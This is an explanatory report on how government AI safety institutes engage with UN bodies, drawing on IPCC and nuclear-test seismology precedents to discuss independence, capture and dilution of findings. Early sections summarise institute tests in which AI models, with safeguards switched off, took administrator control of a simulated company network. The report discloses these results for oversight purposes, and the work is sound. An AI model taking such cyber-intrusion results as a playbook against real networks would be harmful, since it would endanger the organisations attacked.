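# How AI safety institutes engage with United Nations processes while keeping technical independence

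## What AI safety institutes are and what technical independence means

An AI safety institute is a government body, or one working under a government's mandate, that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. Britain opened the first in November 2023. A year later, institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network). In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Some members have also dropped "safety" from their names, including the British institute, which is now the AI Security Institute.

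The United Nations took up AI separately from the institutes. In August 2025, its General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting of governments about it, and neither has a seat for the institutes. Yet the institutes hold test results that few other bodies can produce. The difficulty is getting those results from a handful of national governments to a forum of 193 member states without anyone distorting them.

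### What an institute does

A test that Britain's AI Security Institute published on 1 December 2026 is a fair example of an institute's work. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a "cyber range", a simulated computer network built for practising attacks. This one, called Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's public authority on computer security, helped review its defences. The testers put an AI model on a machine that could reach the network but had no login for it, and gave the model the single goal of gaining administrator control of the research systems. They had not planted a way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

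The range took five months to design, build and secure, and the models solved it the first time the institute used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The institute listed many caveats, including that its testers had switched off the models' safeguards. The simulated company had automated protection but no people or AI agents responding to the attack, and a misconfigured router let the models reach the inner network without first breaking into the outer machines. The institute still regards the result as a lower bound on what these models can do.

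An AI safety institute evaluates AI systems but, unlike a regulator, does not issue orders. The British institute sits within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) describes a body that "is not a regulator", will not certify any system as safe and has no responsibility for release decisions. After Zero Energy, the National Cyber Security Centre, rather than the institute, told British organisations to revisit their risk assessments. The European Commission is the exception among the Network's founders, because its AI Office also enforces the EU's AI Act.

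The line between an institute and a university group is less sharp, since universities build tests too. When the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026, they used a public set of 41 hacking tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), also describes a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models, tested with their safeguards disabled, reached step 28.5. Few academics get to test commercial models without safeguards or before release. The British ministry gave another reason for keeping such work in government, which is that tests bearing on national security need very sensitive knowledge.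 That is probably right, but it means outsiders cannot check results that rely on secret information.

A UN agency answers to all its member states. The constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO), for example, obliges it to provide objective and reliable health information, as Gopinathan, Hoffman and Ottersen note in *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* (2018), and its members can request expert reviews through their common assembly. An AI safety institute answers to one government, or in the Commission's case to one regional authority. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as "technical organisations". They are, but governments own them, so their independence is always partial.

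### The United Nations side

In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN member states promised both a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI. The founding resolution, number 79/325 of 26 August 2025, turned the promise into two bodies; its full title begins *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025). Five actors matter, and they can decide rather different things:

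- The General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, appoints the panel's experts and may decide in 2027 whether the two bodies' terms continue.
- Member states negotiate those terms among themselves and may nominate candidates.
- The secretariat, the UN's permanent staff under the Secretary-General, supports both bodies, while the Secretary-General recommends the list of experts to the Assembly.
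- The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) has 40 members and decides what its yearly assessment of existing research concludes, but it may not prescribe policy.
- The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue), first held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, brings governments and others together to talk, and it sets no rules.

The United Nations states in its published answers about the UN Panel that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the findings do not need UN approval. The founding resolution does not mention AI safety institutes, so they can take part only under general phrases such as "external experts" and "all relevant stakeholders".

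### Five questions about independence

Technical independence is the freedom of experts to choose their methods and state their findings without instruction from governments, companies or the UN. Most expert bodies claim it. Five questions make the claim easier to check:

1. Who sets the topic? Experts may answer freely and still never get the awkward question.
2. Who chooses the experts?
3. Who pays, and can the payer stop?
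4. Who approves the text before the public sees it?
5. Who may publish disagreement? An expert who thinks the report is wrong needs to be able to say so and keep the job.

The answers can depend on whose influence is at issue, so this section covers an institute's own government first, then companies, then the UN.

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government ministry, has £66 million a year, and is directed by a former AI adviser to the prime minister, according to its website. On 29 November 2026, the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the growing risks of AI, warning that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The Prime Minister's Office put the letter online the next day. Burnham had asked the institute to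 publish it, according to 10 Downing Street's press release *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which also announced that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. The warning does not read as though anyone softened it, but a politician chose when the public would see it, and the timing suited a campaign for a G20 agreement.

A former State Department official recalls, in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, that the US institute tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months while leaders of the Commerce Department, the institute's parent, hesitated. The official was close to events, but this is one person's recollection, in an article that argues for more testing of Chinese models. If it is accurate, the institute's scientists were free to test the model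 and reach conclusions but had no power to publish their findings.

Companies influence the institute in a different way. The British ministry promised evaluations "independent of commercial pressures", and public funding does much to secure that independence. But the institute still needs access to the companies' models, preferably before release, and it gets this through what it calls close collaborations. Its vice-chair used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and one of its research directors came from Google DeepMind. There are few other places to recruit people who know how frontier models work, so these careers are weak evidence of company influence. The need for access is a more serious concern, because a developer that can withhold its next model has leverage over the institute even when public money pays for the testing.

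Independence from the UN and its member states begins to matter once institute staff work for or through a UN body. The WHO has decades of experience with this problem. Gopinathan and colleagues interviewed 35 senior WHO staff and concluded that a fully independent advisory committee needs autonomy from whoever convenes or funds it, from its members' employers and from those it advises. An institute scientist on the UN Panel would work for a government, serve on a body convened by the UN, and advise all governments, including their employer. Serving in a "personal capacity", as an individual rather than a representative, is meant to loosen the tie to that employer, but the scientist would still be under contract to it.

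### Capture and dilution

Capture means that an interested party gains control over what an expert body studies or says. For example, a developer might give an institute early access to a new chatbot on the condition that it limits its testing to cyberattacks and does not examine persuasion. The institute's report on cyberattacks could be entirely accurate, but readers could not tell from it that the chatbot is unusually good at persuading people to give away their savings.

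Dilution is the weakening of a finding through selection, negotiation or summary. Suppose an institute reports that three of the four models it tested gave usable instructions for shutting down a water-treatment plant. An expert panel, short of space, writes that "some models" gave such instructions. Diplomats then agree on a sentence about the opportunities and challenges of AI for infrastructure, which is also accurate but leaves out the warning.

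Dilution is much easier to prove than capture at the stage of choosing topics, because anyone can compare the original with the final text, while capture at that stage leaves no original to compare. A summary can also overstate a finding. For example, a summary would make the Zero Energy result sound worse than it was if it said that AI models broke into a hardened network in every completed run but left out the faulty router and the absence of defenders.

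### Credible, relevant and legitimate

Keeping experts well away from politics would guard against some of this, but it would also tend to make their advice less useful. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2003) found in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* that efforts to put science to use are more likely to work when the information is salient, credible and legitimate at once. They drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a paper on eruption warnings.

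The group had defined the terms in a working paper, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002). Information is credible if its audience thinks it is scientifically sound. It is salient, or relevant, if it bears on a decision the audience faces and arrives in time. It is legitimate if the audience believes the process was fair and took account of its concerns. Because all three are judgements by an audience, a report accepted in London can be rejected in Nairobi. People who cannot judge the science themselves go by who took part and which organisations backed the work. Most diplomats cannot judge the science behind a cyber range, so they rely heavily on visible independence when deciding whether its results are credible.

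Cash and colleagues argue that advice must meet a threshold for each quality, and that falling short on one can make it ineffective even if it is strong in the other two. Governments largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment, a scientific review meant for the parties to the UN biodiversity treaty, because it addressed questions they were not asking. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, participants from developing countries questioned the process because it included so few of their own scientists.

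Raising one quality can lower another. Involving officials in framing the questions makes the answers more relevant but makes the science look political. Excluding them protects credibility, but the experts may then spend two years on work that nobody needs. Wider participation adds legitimacy, though it can make the question less clear or make the science look negotiated. WHO staff described much the same trade-offs to Gopinathan and colleagues.

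The institutes' weak point at the UN is legitimacy. Their tests are technically strong, but most member states have no institute and no say in what the existing ones test. *Safer together*, an essay by members of the think tank The Future Society published shortly before the Network's first meeting in 2024, recommends that the Network take part in UN processes selectively, to preserve its independence and specialist focus, and that the UN balance the institutes' input with that of other states. It also warns of capture by industry. Timing also affects relevance, since a yearly UN report could easily miss a large change in what AI models can do. In April 2026 the British institute reported the first AI model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a weakly defended network, and by December two models had completed a far harder one.

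The trade-offs can sometimes be avoided. Adding scientists from developing countries to a panel dominated by rich countries, for example, can improve all three qualities because they bring knowledge the panel lacked. Cash and colleagues admit they found no formula for balancing the qualities. Their cases concern water, fisheries, farming and El Niño forecasts, where no private company controlled access to the thing under study. The framework is more useful for identifying where advice may fail than for predicting whether it will.

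### How an institute's knowledge can reach the UN

An AI safety institute has no formal place in either UN body, but it can engage with them through five routes. These differ mostly in who controls the knowledge as it passes from the institute to the UN.

- Published papers that others cite. The UN Panel's task is to synthesise existing research, so its members can use an institute's evaluation like any other study. The institute gives up no freedom by this route. It has no say over what the Panel picks, however, and nobody can cite a result that a ministry is holding back.
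- Staff on a national delegation. A government can bring its institute's scientists to the Global Dialogue. They then have the ear of other governments, and they speak for their own.
- Individuals whom the General Assembly appoints. The founding resolution bars UN employees from the Panel but not employees of governments, so an institute scientist can apply. Such a member owes the Panel a personal judgement, and goes back to a government desk afterwards.
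- Informal consultation. The Panel may consult outside experts, which is quick and suits a fast-moving subject. Nothing in the resolution requires a public record of whom it asked or what they answered, so an outsider would struggle to detect capture here.
- Reports by other bodies. The British institute, then still the AI Safety Institute, counted among its first steps the launch of an independent international review of AI safety science under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. That review became the International AI Safety Report, which is separate from the UN Panel's reports but available to the Panel as a source. A test result that travels this way has to survive two rounds of selection by different groups of experts, with a chance of dilution at each.

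## Before 2023: How earlier UN processes divided control between governments and experts

Two earlier bodies had to get governments with opposing interests to accept expert findings. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, assesses research on climate change for 195 governments. The Group of Scientific Experts worked on ways to detect nuclear tests from 1976 to 1996, as part of the disarmament talks in Geneva. The Group is the closer precedent for AI safety institutes because it drew on national technical institutes, while the IPCC's authors are mostly university researchers. People who write about AI and the UN still usually start with the IPCC.

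### Who controls what in an IPCC report

An IPCC assessment has separate reports on climate science, on impacts and on mitigation, meaning ways to cut emissions. Each runs to more than 1,000 pages and comes with a summary for policymakers of a few dozen. Governments have far more power over the summaries than over the reports, under procedures that the IPCC (2013) has amended several times since 1999:

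| Stage | What governments do | What scientists do |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | Decide whether to have a report, and agree its scope, outline, schedule and budget | Help draft the outline at a preparatory meeting |
| Authors | Nominate candidates | The bureau, an elected leadership group, selects authors and may add people whom no government nominated |
| Drafts | Comment in writing on the second draft and the summary | Decide how to answer each comment |
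| Summary | Agree to every line | Advise whether each change fits the full report |
| Full report | Accept it as a whole | Write it and stay responsible for its content |

Governments get their first chance to keep a subject out of an IPCC report when they agree its outline. Drawing on eight years of observing IPCC meetings, De Pryck reports in *Governmental Approval* that some countries have opposed the words "fossil fuel" at this stage. Report authors still have a good deal of freedom in how they treat each topic. Keeping a subject out altogether would be a form of capture that is hard to prove.

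A government cannot count on getting a particular author appointed to an IPCC assessment. *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026) reports that the IPCC's bureau chose 721 authors from 2,858 nominations for the assessment that ended in 2023. A government also cannot force a change to the draft report by commenting on it. Authors have to take account of the comments, and the IPCC later publishes the comments with the authors' answers.

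Governments have more control than experts over the summary because they must approve it line by line before publication. The session usually takes about a week. Staff project the text on a screen, the experts who wrote the passage sit on the podium, and delegates ask for changes. If the argument drags on, the chair sends the countries concerned to a side room with those experts. If they still disagree, governments can record the disagreement, for example in a footnote, or delete the passage.

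The IPCC's governing principles do not give governments a formal veto. When consensus fails, dissenting governments explain their views and can have them recorded. But delegates do not like to see their country named in a summary, and everyone wants to finish, so deleting the disputed text is often easier. "Any diplomat can veto any sentence," Charles Kolstad, an economist and IPCC author, told Howard (2014) in *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies*.

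Governments' reluctance to be named as objectors can also help the scientists. At a 1995 session, the Saudi delegate Mohammad Al Sabban objected to text already settled in a side meeting, and the climate scientist Ben Santer lost his temper. Al Sabban replied that an author's job was "to serve the governments of the world, not to have an independent opinion", according to *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024). Saudi Arabia dropped the objection when it faced being the only country named in a footnote.

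Authors can also block some changes, because altering a statement without their consent would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. De Pryck retells the philosopher John Broome's account of how governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice in 2014. The authors threatened to resign, the delegates became more cooperative, and the two sides agreed on a text the next day. Lead authors must also record scientifically valid views even if they do not fit the consensus. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, cited this duty in slides that ENSSER (2025), a European scientists' network, has put online.

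The full report is much better protected from government influence. Governments accept it without going through it line by line, and its cover must state that they have not approved it in detail. However, authors may still change the report after acceptance to make it consistent with the summary, so a sentence that diplomats negotiated can lead to edits in the underlying chapters. The authors must list these changes in writing.

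All governments have the same rights at approval sessions, but few use them much. Hughes counted interventions in published records of the three sessions that approved the 2021 and 2022 summaries. Around 30 governments took part regularly. The EU and its member countries, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States accounted for 59 per cent of the interventions. Most countries that have attended such meetings send one delegate, who cannot attend the plenary and a side meeting at the same time.

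### The 2014 mitigation summary

The best-documented dispute took place in Berlin in April 2014, when 107 governments met for six days to approve the summary on mitigation, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014). Governments were then also negotiating what became the Paris Agreement. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had set numerical emissions limits for developed countries only, and many developing countries wanted to keep that division.

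The draft summary sorted countries into four groups by income. Upper-middle-income countries, which include China and Brazil, accounted for 75 per cent of the rise in global emissions from 2000 to 2010, according to a Princeton press release that SpaceDaily republished. One of the deleted figures, which RealClimate (2014) reproduced, showed that emissions in rich countries had stagnated. A delegate could easily read these findings as an argument that countries like China should limit their emissions too.

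Governments had already disagreed over the draft in their written comments before the Berlin meeting. China complained that it highlighted recent emissions and neglected both the long-term record and emissions per person. Another comment, which Hughes groups with the positions of developed countries, wanted the summary to mention the growth of Asian coal use. David Victor, one of the report's authors, told Howard in an interview that the objectors in Berlin included Brazil, China, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia. A side meeting held over three days failed to resolve the dispute. Governments then deleted four figures and all the related text, including references to the same material in the full report.

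They also cut almost 75 per cent of a section on international cooperation in a side meeting. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped to write the section, spent two hours in the meeting and complained in an open letter that the result was "a summary by policy-makers, not a summary for them".

In July 2014 the journal *Science* printed some of the deleted material, along with three articles by people who had worked on the report and disagreed about what had gone wrong. Victor and two colleagues objected that a few countries could block findings that many scientists had spent years reviewing. Victor told Howard that he would like a firmer line between diplomats and scientists, but could not imagine governments agreeing to one.

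Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha (2014), in *Climate policy. Political implications of data presentation*, thought that complaints of government overreach were too simple. Income groups are not a neutral way to present emissions, because some countries move quickly from one group to another, a few big ones dominate the totals, and the result depends on the year chosen for sorting them. They wanted scientists and governments to talk more and earlier, while keeping the approval procedure. Victor doubted that earlier talks would have helped, since almost none of the 38,000 comments on the drafts had hinted at the dispute. The comments that Hughes quotes suggest that there were some warnings, even if only a few.

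Ottmar Edenhofer, who had co-chaired the work on the report, wrote the third article with his colleague Jan Minx. *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics* (Pidcock, 2014) reports that they considered the summary still scientifically credible because authors had checked each change against the report. But Edenhofer regretted the loss of material on how well past climate policies had worked. In PIK's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), he argued that the IPCC risked becoming less relevant to policy if it could not find a way to present such assessments in summaries that governments approve.

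Dubash and colleagues are right that the choice of groups was partly political, but governments still diluted the summary by removing well-supported figures because they feared how other governments would use them in Paris. These accounts come from the authors' side, and some of the writers had their own text removed, but they agree on what happened. The full report kept all the removed material, so Victor and the others could show exactly what the summary left out, though governments had already approved it by then.

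### How much governments usually change

The bad week in Berlin is weak evidence of how government control normally affects IPCC summaries. In Associated Press' *UN climate report balances science and politics* (2014), Chris Field, who co-chaired the IPCC's work on impacts, said that scientists can add findings to the summary or remove them, while governments can only remove them. He thought this explained the measured tone of IPCC findings, and he also found many of the governments' interventions very helpful.

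Governments also add text. Hughes cites a 2016 study by Mach and colleagues, which found that summaries in two rounds of reports grew by 17 to 53 per cent on average during approval. The 2022 mitigation summary grew from 31 pages to 53. Some additions clarify the text or bring in findings from the full report that a government needs. Others make it less clear or weaken it. According to the record, Saudi Arabia asked seven times in 2022 to add the word "unabated" to sentences about cutting emissions, which would have limited those sentences to emissions that are not captured.

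Crippa and Bayer made the most detailed comparison, though it concerns the written comments before the final session. They compared the draft of the 2022 mitigation summary with the version revised after those comments. Research assistants recorded whether the summary's authors had worked each of the 4,954 government comments into the text and whether they had deleted anything in response. The main analysis covers 3,646 comments that made a single, substantive point about one passage. Although governments cannot insist on changes at this stage, the summary's authors on average took up 31 per cent of comments and cut text in response to 8 per cent.

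Comments were also more likely to be adopted when they came from the country where the passage's authors worked. The United States, which had more authors than any other country, got 37 per cent of its comments into the text. Crippa and Bayer suspect career motives, since academics benefit when a prominent report matches their government's research priorities. They found no sign that authors who worked for governments favoured their own governments. That is mildly encouraging for AI institutes, whose staff also work for governments, but only about 5 per cent of the report's authors worked for national ministries.

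Crippa and Bayer's evidence for the career explanation is weaker. In their survey experiment, the nationality of the government behind a comment did not affect whether IPCC authors accepted it. Crippa and Bayer attribute this to the artificial setting, in which each author decided alone and could not point to the full report as justification. They may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

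### What governments give in return

The usual defence of approval is that it commits governments to the text. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told heads of government in 2009 that their own governments had approved the latest report and therefore had "full ownership of its contents". Dubash and colleagues made the same point after Berlin, arguing that approval sets an IPCC summary apart from any number of technical reports. The IPCC (2024) also argues that line-by-line discussion makes the statements as direct, clear and unambiguous as possible, which is true of many edits but hardly of "unabated".

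A better argument for government approval is fairness. Fourteen countries supplied 60 per cent of the authors who drafted the summaries in the last two rounds, and the United States, Germany and Britain alone supplied about a third. For many countries, approval is the only stage at which they can challenge how scientists from rich countries have framed a problem. Hughes shows small island states using approval this way, often in support of the authors.

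Approving an IPCC summary makes it awkward for a government to dispute the science afterwards, but does not oblige it to act on the findings. De Pryck counts approval among the main reasons why policymakers regard IPCC reports as legitimate, and notes that campaigners now use the approved summaries as evidence in court. But in 2018 the United States approved a summary on 1.5°C of warming and immediately put on record that this did not mean it endorsed all the findings. Later that year it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the report at the UN climate conference.

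Governments also control the timetable, and they have used this power to more damaging effect in the current round. In February 2025 they agreed the outlines of the next three reports, but in October they could agree only on the work plan for 2026, according to the IPCC. Carbon Brief's *IPCC* (2026) reports that a meeting in Bangkok in March 2026 ended with countries repeating their positions. They disagree largely about whether the reports should be ready for the 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement. A government that expects unwelcome conclusions does not need to dispute the wording of a report if it can delay the report until after the review.

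The scientists have kept working, and in 2026 the IPCC invited experts to review a first draft even though governments had not agreed when the finished reports should come out. Governments may be able to settle the schedule by a vote, because when consensus fails on a procedural question, the IPCC follows the general regulations of the World Meteorological Organization, which allow votes. But outvoting a large country would be risky, because the IPCC needs that country to approve the summary.

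The UN-linked Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) borrowed much of this design. Governments help to set the scope of its reports and approve the summaries. In other ways it is more flexible than the IPCC. It sets up expert groups for particular topics and dissolves them afterwards, and it draws on a wider range of sources, including Indigenous knowledge. Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* gives its cycle as about three years, compared with six or seven for the IPCC. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) also describes its approval of summaries as less detailed, but De Pryck treats both bodies as places where governments negotiate the text.

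### The seismologists of Geneva

The Group of Scientific Experts had a narrower job. In the 1970s many governments wanted a treaty to ban all nuclear tests, but the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether anyone could verify one. Underground tests were hard to verify because a small explosion can look like an earthquake on a distant seismometer. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) recounts that experts had met in Geneva on and off since 1958, when the British delegation proposed a network of 160 to 170 control posts. Those meetings ended in 1973 without a treaty. Sweden then suggested a standing group, and the Geneva disarmament conference created it on 22 July 1976.

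Governments sent the experts, mostly seismologists and often from state or state-backed institutes. Ola Dahlman, who chaired the Group from 1982, spent his whole career at Sweden's defence research institute, according to the Asan Institute. Norway sent Svein Mykkeltveit of NORSAR, its seismic research centre, who helped plan the Group's largest trial and advised his foreign ministry on the treaty. None of these experts served in a personal capacity. The Group adopted its 1984 report unanimously, as Dahlman told the Conference on Disarmament (1984), so in practice each delegation had to find it acceptable.

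The work stayed technical more because of the question the Group was given than because of its members' status. The Group's full name referred to "International Co-operative Measures to Detect and Identify Seismic Events" and mentioned neither bombs nor treaties. Its members had to specify the components of a worldwide monitoring network and estimate what it could detect. Diplomats would judge whether that was good enough to police a ban. A Soviet and an American seismologist could therefore agree on how well a station recorded a tremor while their governments disagreed about the implications.

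The Group also ran three trials to test whether equipment, communication lines and common procedures worked across dozens of countries, which a design on paper could not show. In 1984 national centres exchanged basic measurements, such as the arrival times of seismic waves. The second trial, in 1991, added full digital recordings of the waves, so analysts in one country could check the readings of another. The third began in 1995, when treaty negotiations were already under way, and rehearsed the whole system, with stations sending data to an international centre.

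The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 adopted the Group's design as the seismic part of its monitoring system, alongside three other networks that detect sound in the sea, sound in the air, and radioactive particles. Until 2006, Dahlman led the technical work on verification at the organisation preparing for the treaty. As before, the international centre sends out data and analysis, and each government decides for itself whether an event was a nuclear test. The treaty has still not entered into force because several countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it, but the monitoring network is already operating.

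The Group's work took twenty years, and for much of that time the Cold War made a treaty unlikely. The Group was useful in the end because its method was ready when a treaty became politically possible.

### What carries over to AI

The IPCC's best protection against dilution is that governments do not edit the full report line by line, so once it is published, anyone can compare it with the summary and see what diplomats removed. This would work for AI too. The IPCC keeps its drafts confidential until governments have accepted the report, but AI institutes could go further and publish their evaluations in full before diplomats start on a summary, whatever a UN body does with them later. Naming dissenters is another easy safeguard, since a government may drop a minor objection if it has to put its name to it.

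Line-by-line approval is a much worse fit, mainly because it takes so long. A climate summary stays broadly true for years, but AI models beat the British institute's hardest cyber range eight months after a model first beat an easy one. A report on an IPCC timetable would cover neither result until the 2030s. Governments would also use delay to obstruct reports, as they have with the next climate reports. Pouget and colleagues accepted that a government-led process would be slow and less independent, but still recommended it for the UN in 2024 because the UN is best at winning political acceptance. They wanted a separate body of scientists to handle the risks of advanced AI every year. Member states have since freed the UN Panel from government approval instead.

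Secrecy causes a deeper problem because it makes findings harder to defend. An IPCC author who refuses a change can cite the underlying chapter and the research it draws on, which anyone can read. Much of the best evidence about advanced AI belongs to companies, as Pouget and colleagues note, and important research often appears without peer review. An institute scientist whose finding relies on confidential access to a model could tell a sceptical delegate little more than that the test took place.

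The Geneva seismologists are the more practical example for the institutes. They were government employees acting under instruction, but their work still earned trust because the question was narrow and several countries measured the same events together. Institutes could similarly agree on how to test a model for a given ability, run joint trials and compare their results, and leave governments to decide how much of that ability is too much.

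The comparison has limits. Seismologists could improve their methods for two decades because earthquakes stayed the same, whereas an AI test can be out of date within months. Tremors from an underground explosion also cross borders, so Norway could record a Soviet test without Soviet permission. Downloadable models come closest to this, since any institute with enough computing power can examine them. For other models, an institute needs the developer's permission to measure anything beyond what ordinary customers can access.

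## 2023 to 2024: Institutes form outside the UN, and the UN takes a seat on their report

The UN Secretary-General convened an advisory body on AI on 26 October 2023, and Britain opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 November. The summit began a British-led effort among governments that produced AI safety institutes. Over the next year, the institutes formed a network, and the British institute began hosting an international scientific report. The UN had one seat on the panel that advised the report's chair and none in the network.

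### From Bletchley to San Francisco

Other governments soon copied the British institute. By mid-2024 the United States, Japan and Singapore had set up their own, and the EU had an AI Office with a safety unit, according to the Atlantic Council (2024), an American think tank.

Ten countries and the EU agreed to connect these bodies at a second summit, in Seoul, on 21 May 2024. The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the UK government published, lists Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, the United States and the EU. They expressed a "shared ambition" to develop a network "among key partners", but committed themselves to little. Proposed steps included exchanging tests and sharing information about what models can do, "as appropriate".

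The Seoul statement does not mention the UN, and the leaders planned their scientific cooperation without it. They acknowledged the UN as a place for political discussion in the broader declaration to which the statement was annexed, where they welcomed the talks on the Global Digital Compact and looked forward to the final report of the UN advisory body (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2024).

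The Network held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were institutes and offices from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, plus the European Commission. Kenya had not signed in Seoul, while Germany and Italy now took part only through the EU, as Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) noted in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), dated 21 November, the members chose four areas of work:

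- Research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, with members sharing the most relevant results.
- Testing, where they would work towards common best practices and might run joint exercises.
- Guidance, such as a shared approach to interpreting test results.
- Inclusion of countries and organisations outside the group.

On inclusion, the members planned to "actively engage countries, partners, and stakeholders in all regions of the world" and to share information and technical tools in an accessible way, so that more people could take part in the science of AI safety. This offered outsiders help but not a say in the work. The mission statement has no procedure for joining and, like the Seoul statement, no reference to the UN.

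Shortly before the meeting, Adan and colleagues wrote that the Network was better understood as a gathering of separate bodies than as a single organisation. It had no formal way to decide who was eligible or to make decisions, and no secretariat, so the British and American institutes did most of the organising. A UN official who wanted the Network's view would have had to write to one of its members.

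### Who controls the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is older than the Network and has much clearer rules. Britain commissioned it at Bletchley with the support of 28 countries and the EU. The British government chose Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who already sat on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, to chair it, according to the UK government's page on the *International AI Safety Report* (2024). In 2026 Bengio also became co-chair of the UN Panel. The British institute and Mila, the Montreal AI research institute with which Bengio is affiliated, host the report's secretariat.

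*International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the UK government's rules for the report, gives the chair the final decision on scope, choice of writers and wording. The secretariat handles recruitment and advises on whom to choose, but the chair appoints the writers. Governments and international organisations nominate the members of an Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice to comment on drafts. The secretariat collects the comments and coordinates the edits. If the panel cannot agree, the chair decides. Panel members then see a nearly final version, and any who still disagree can put a dissenting view in a footnote or an appendix, a right the rules do not give writers.

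Ireland used this right in the interim report of May 2024. According to Pouget and colleagues, its representative thought the general tone "excessively negative". The objection led to a note and the text stayed as the chair wanted it, whereas in an IPCC approval session it could have led to days of bargaining over the text. The UK government said that the IPCC and similar bodies had inspired the report's principles, but the report's approval process was nearly the opposite of the IPCC's.

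The UN, 30 countries, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, each had a nominee for the first full edition, published in January 2025. The UN nominated Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy on technology. He could comment on the drafts and report the findings to the UN, but had no more power over the text than the nominee from Chile or Rwanda.

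Several other panel members also worked for governments, some of them in bodies connected to the institutes. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists an EU nominee from the EU's AI Office and a US nominee from the Department of Commerce, the parent of the US institute. Britain nominated the chief scientific adviser of the ministry that houses its institute. Brazil, Chile and China nominated academics, and Japan nominated a Sony executive. The rules call all of them "representatives", so they did not serve in a personal capacity.

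Governments therefore have little influence on the International AI Safety Report at the stage where they most influence IPCC reports, but they have more earlier on. Britain wrote the rules alone, as Pouget and colleagues point out, and the first mandate ran for only a year. The British state owns the copyright, and civil servants coordinate edits between the panel and the writers. Bengio wrote in the 2025 foreword that it had been important to secure the British government's agreement to the scientists' complete independence. There is no sign that Britain broke this agreement, but outsiders would find a breach hard to spot because the report's rules, unlike the IPCC's, do not require anyone to publish comments and answers. Readers learn only of disagreements that a panel member insists on recording.

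Giving the chair the last word protects the text from governments, but it also makes the report depend on one person's judgement. Bengio had already warned publicly that AI could threaten human existence, so a government that finds the report too gloomy can say that the chair's views decided its tone, whether or not they did. To guard against this, the rules call for writers with a range of views and a fair account of expert disagreement.

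### The 2025 and 2026 editions

The lists of contributors in the January 2025 edition and in its successor, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), show what changed in a year:

| | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nominators of the advisory panel | 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD | 29 countries, without the United States, and the same three organisations |
| Control of the content | The writers, led by the chair, had "full discretion" | The same, and the panel gave "technical feedback only" |
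| Secretariat staff | 8 at the British institute, 2 at Mila | 9 at the British institute, 5 at Mila |
| Companies that reviewed drafts | 14, among them Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta | 18, now with OpenAI |
| Scope | Risks of general-purpose AI, including bias, privacy, copyright and the environment | "Emerging risks" from the most capable systems |
| Ministers' forewords | France and Britain | Britain and India |

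The American departure tested the rules. The UK government's list of panel members from July 2025 still included a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce. By February 2026 the United States was no longer on the list of nominators. Bengio confirmed that it had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to back the final version. It is unclear whether Washington disliked the content or was simply withdrawing from international agreements, as it did elsewhere that winter. Bengio's team published anyway. Under line-by-line approval, the United States could have demanded deletions in return for its consent, and the others might have agreed. Publishing without its consent avoided this, but the report lost the backing of the government with the most leading AI developers under its jurisdiction.

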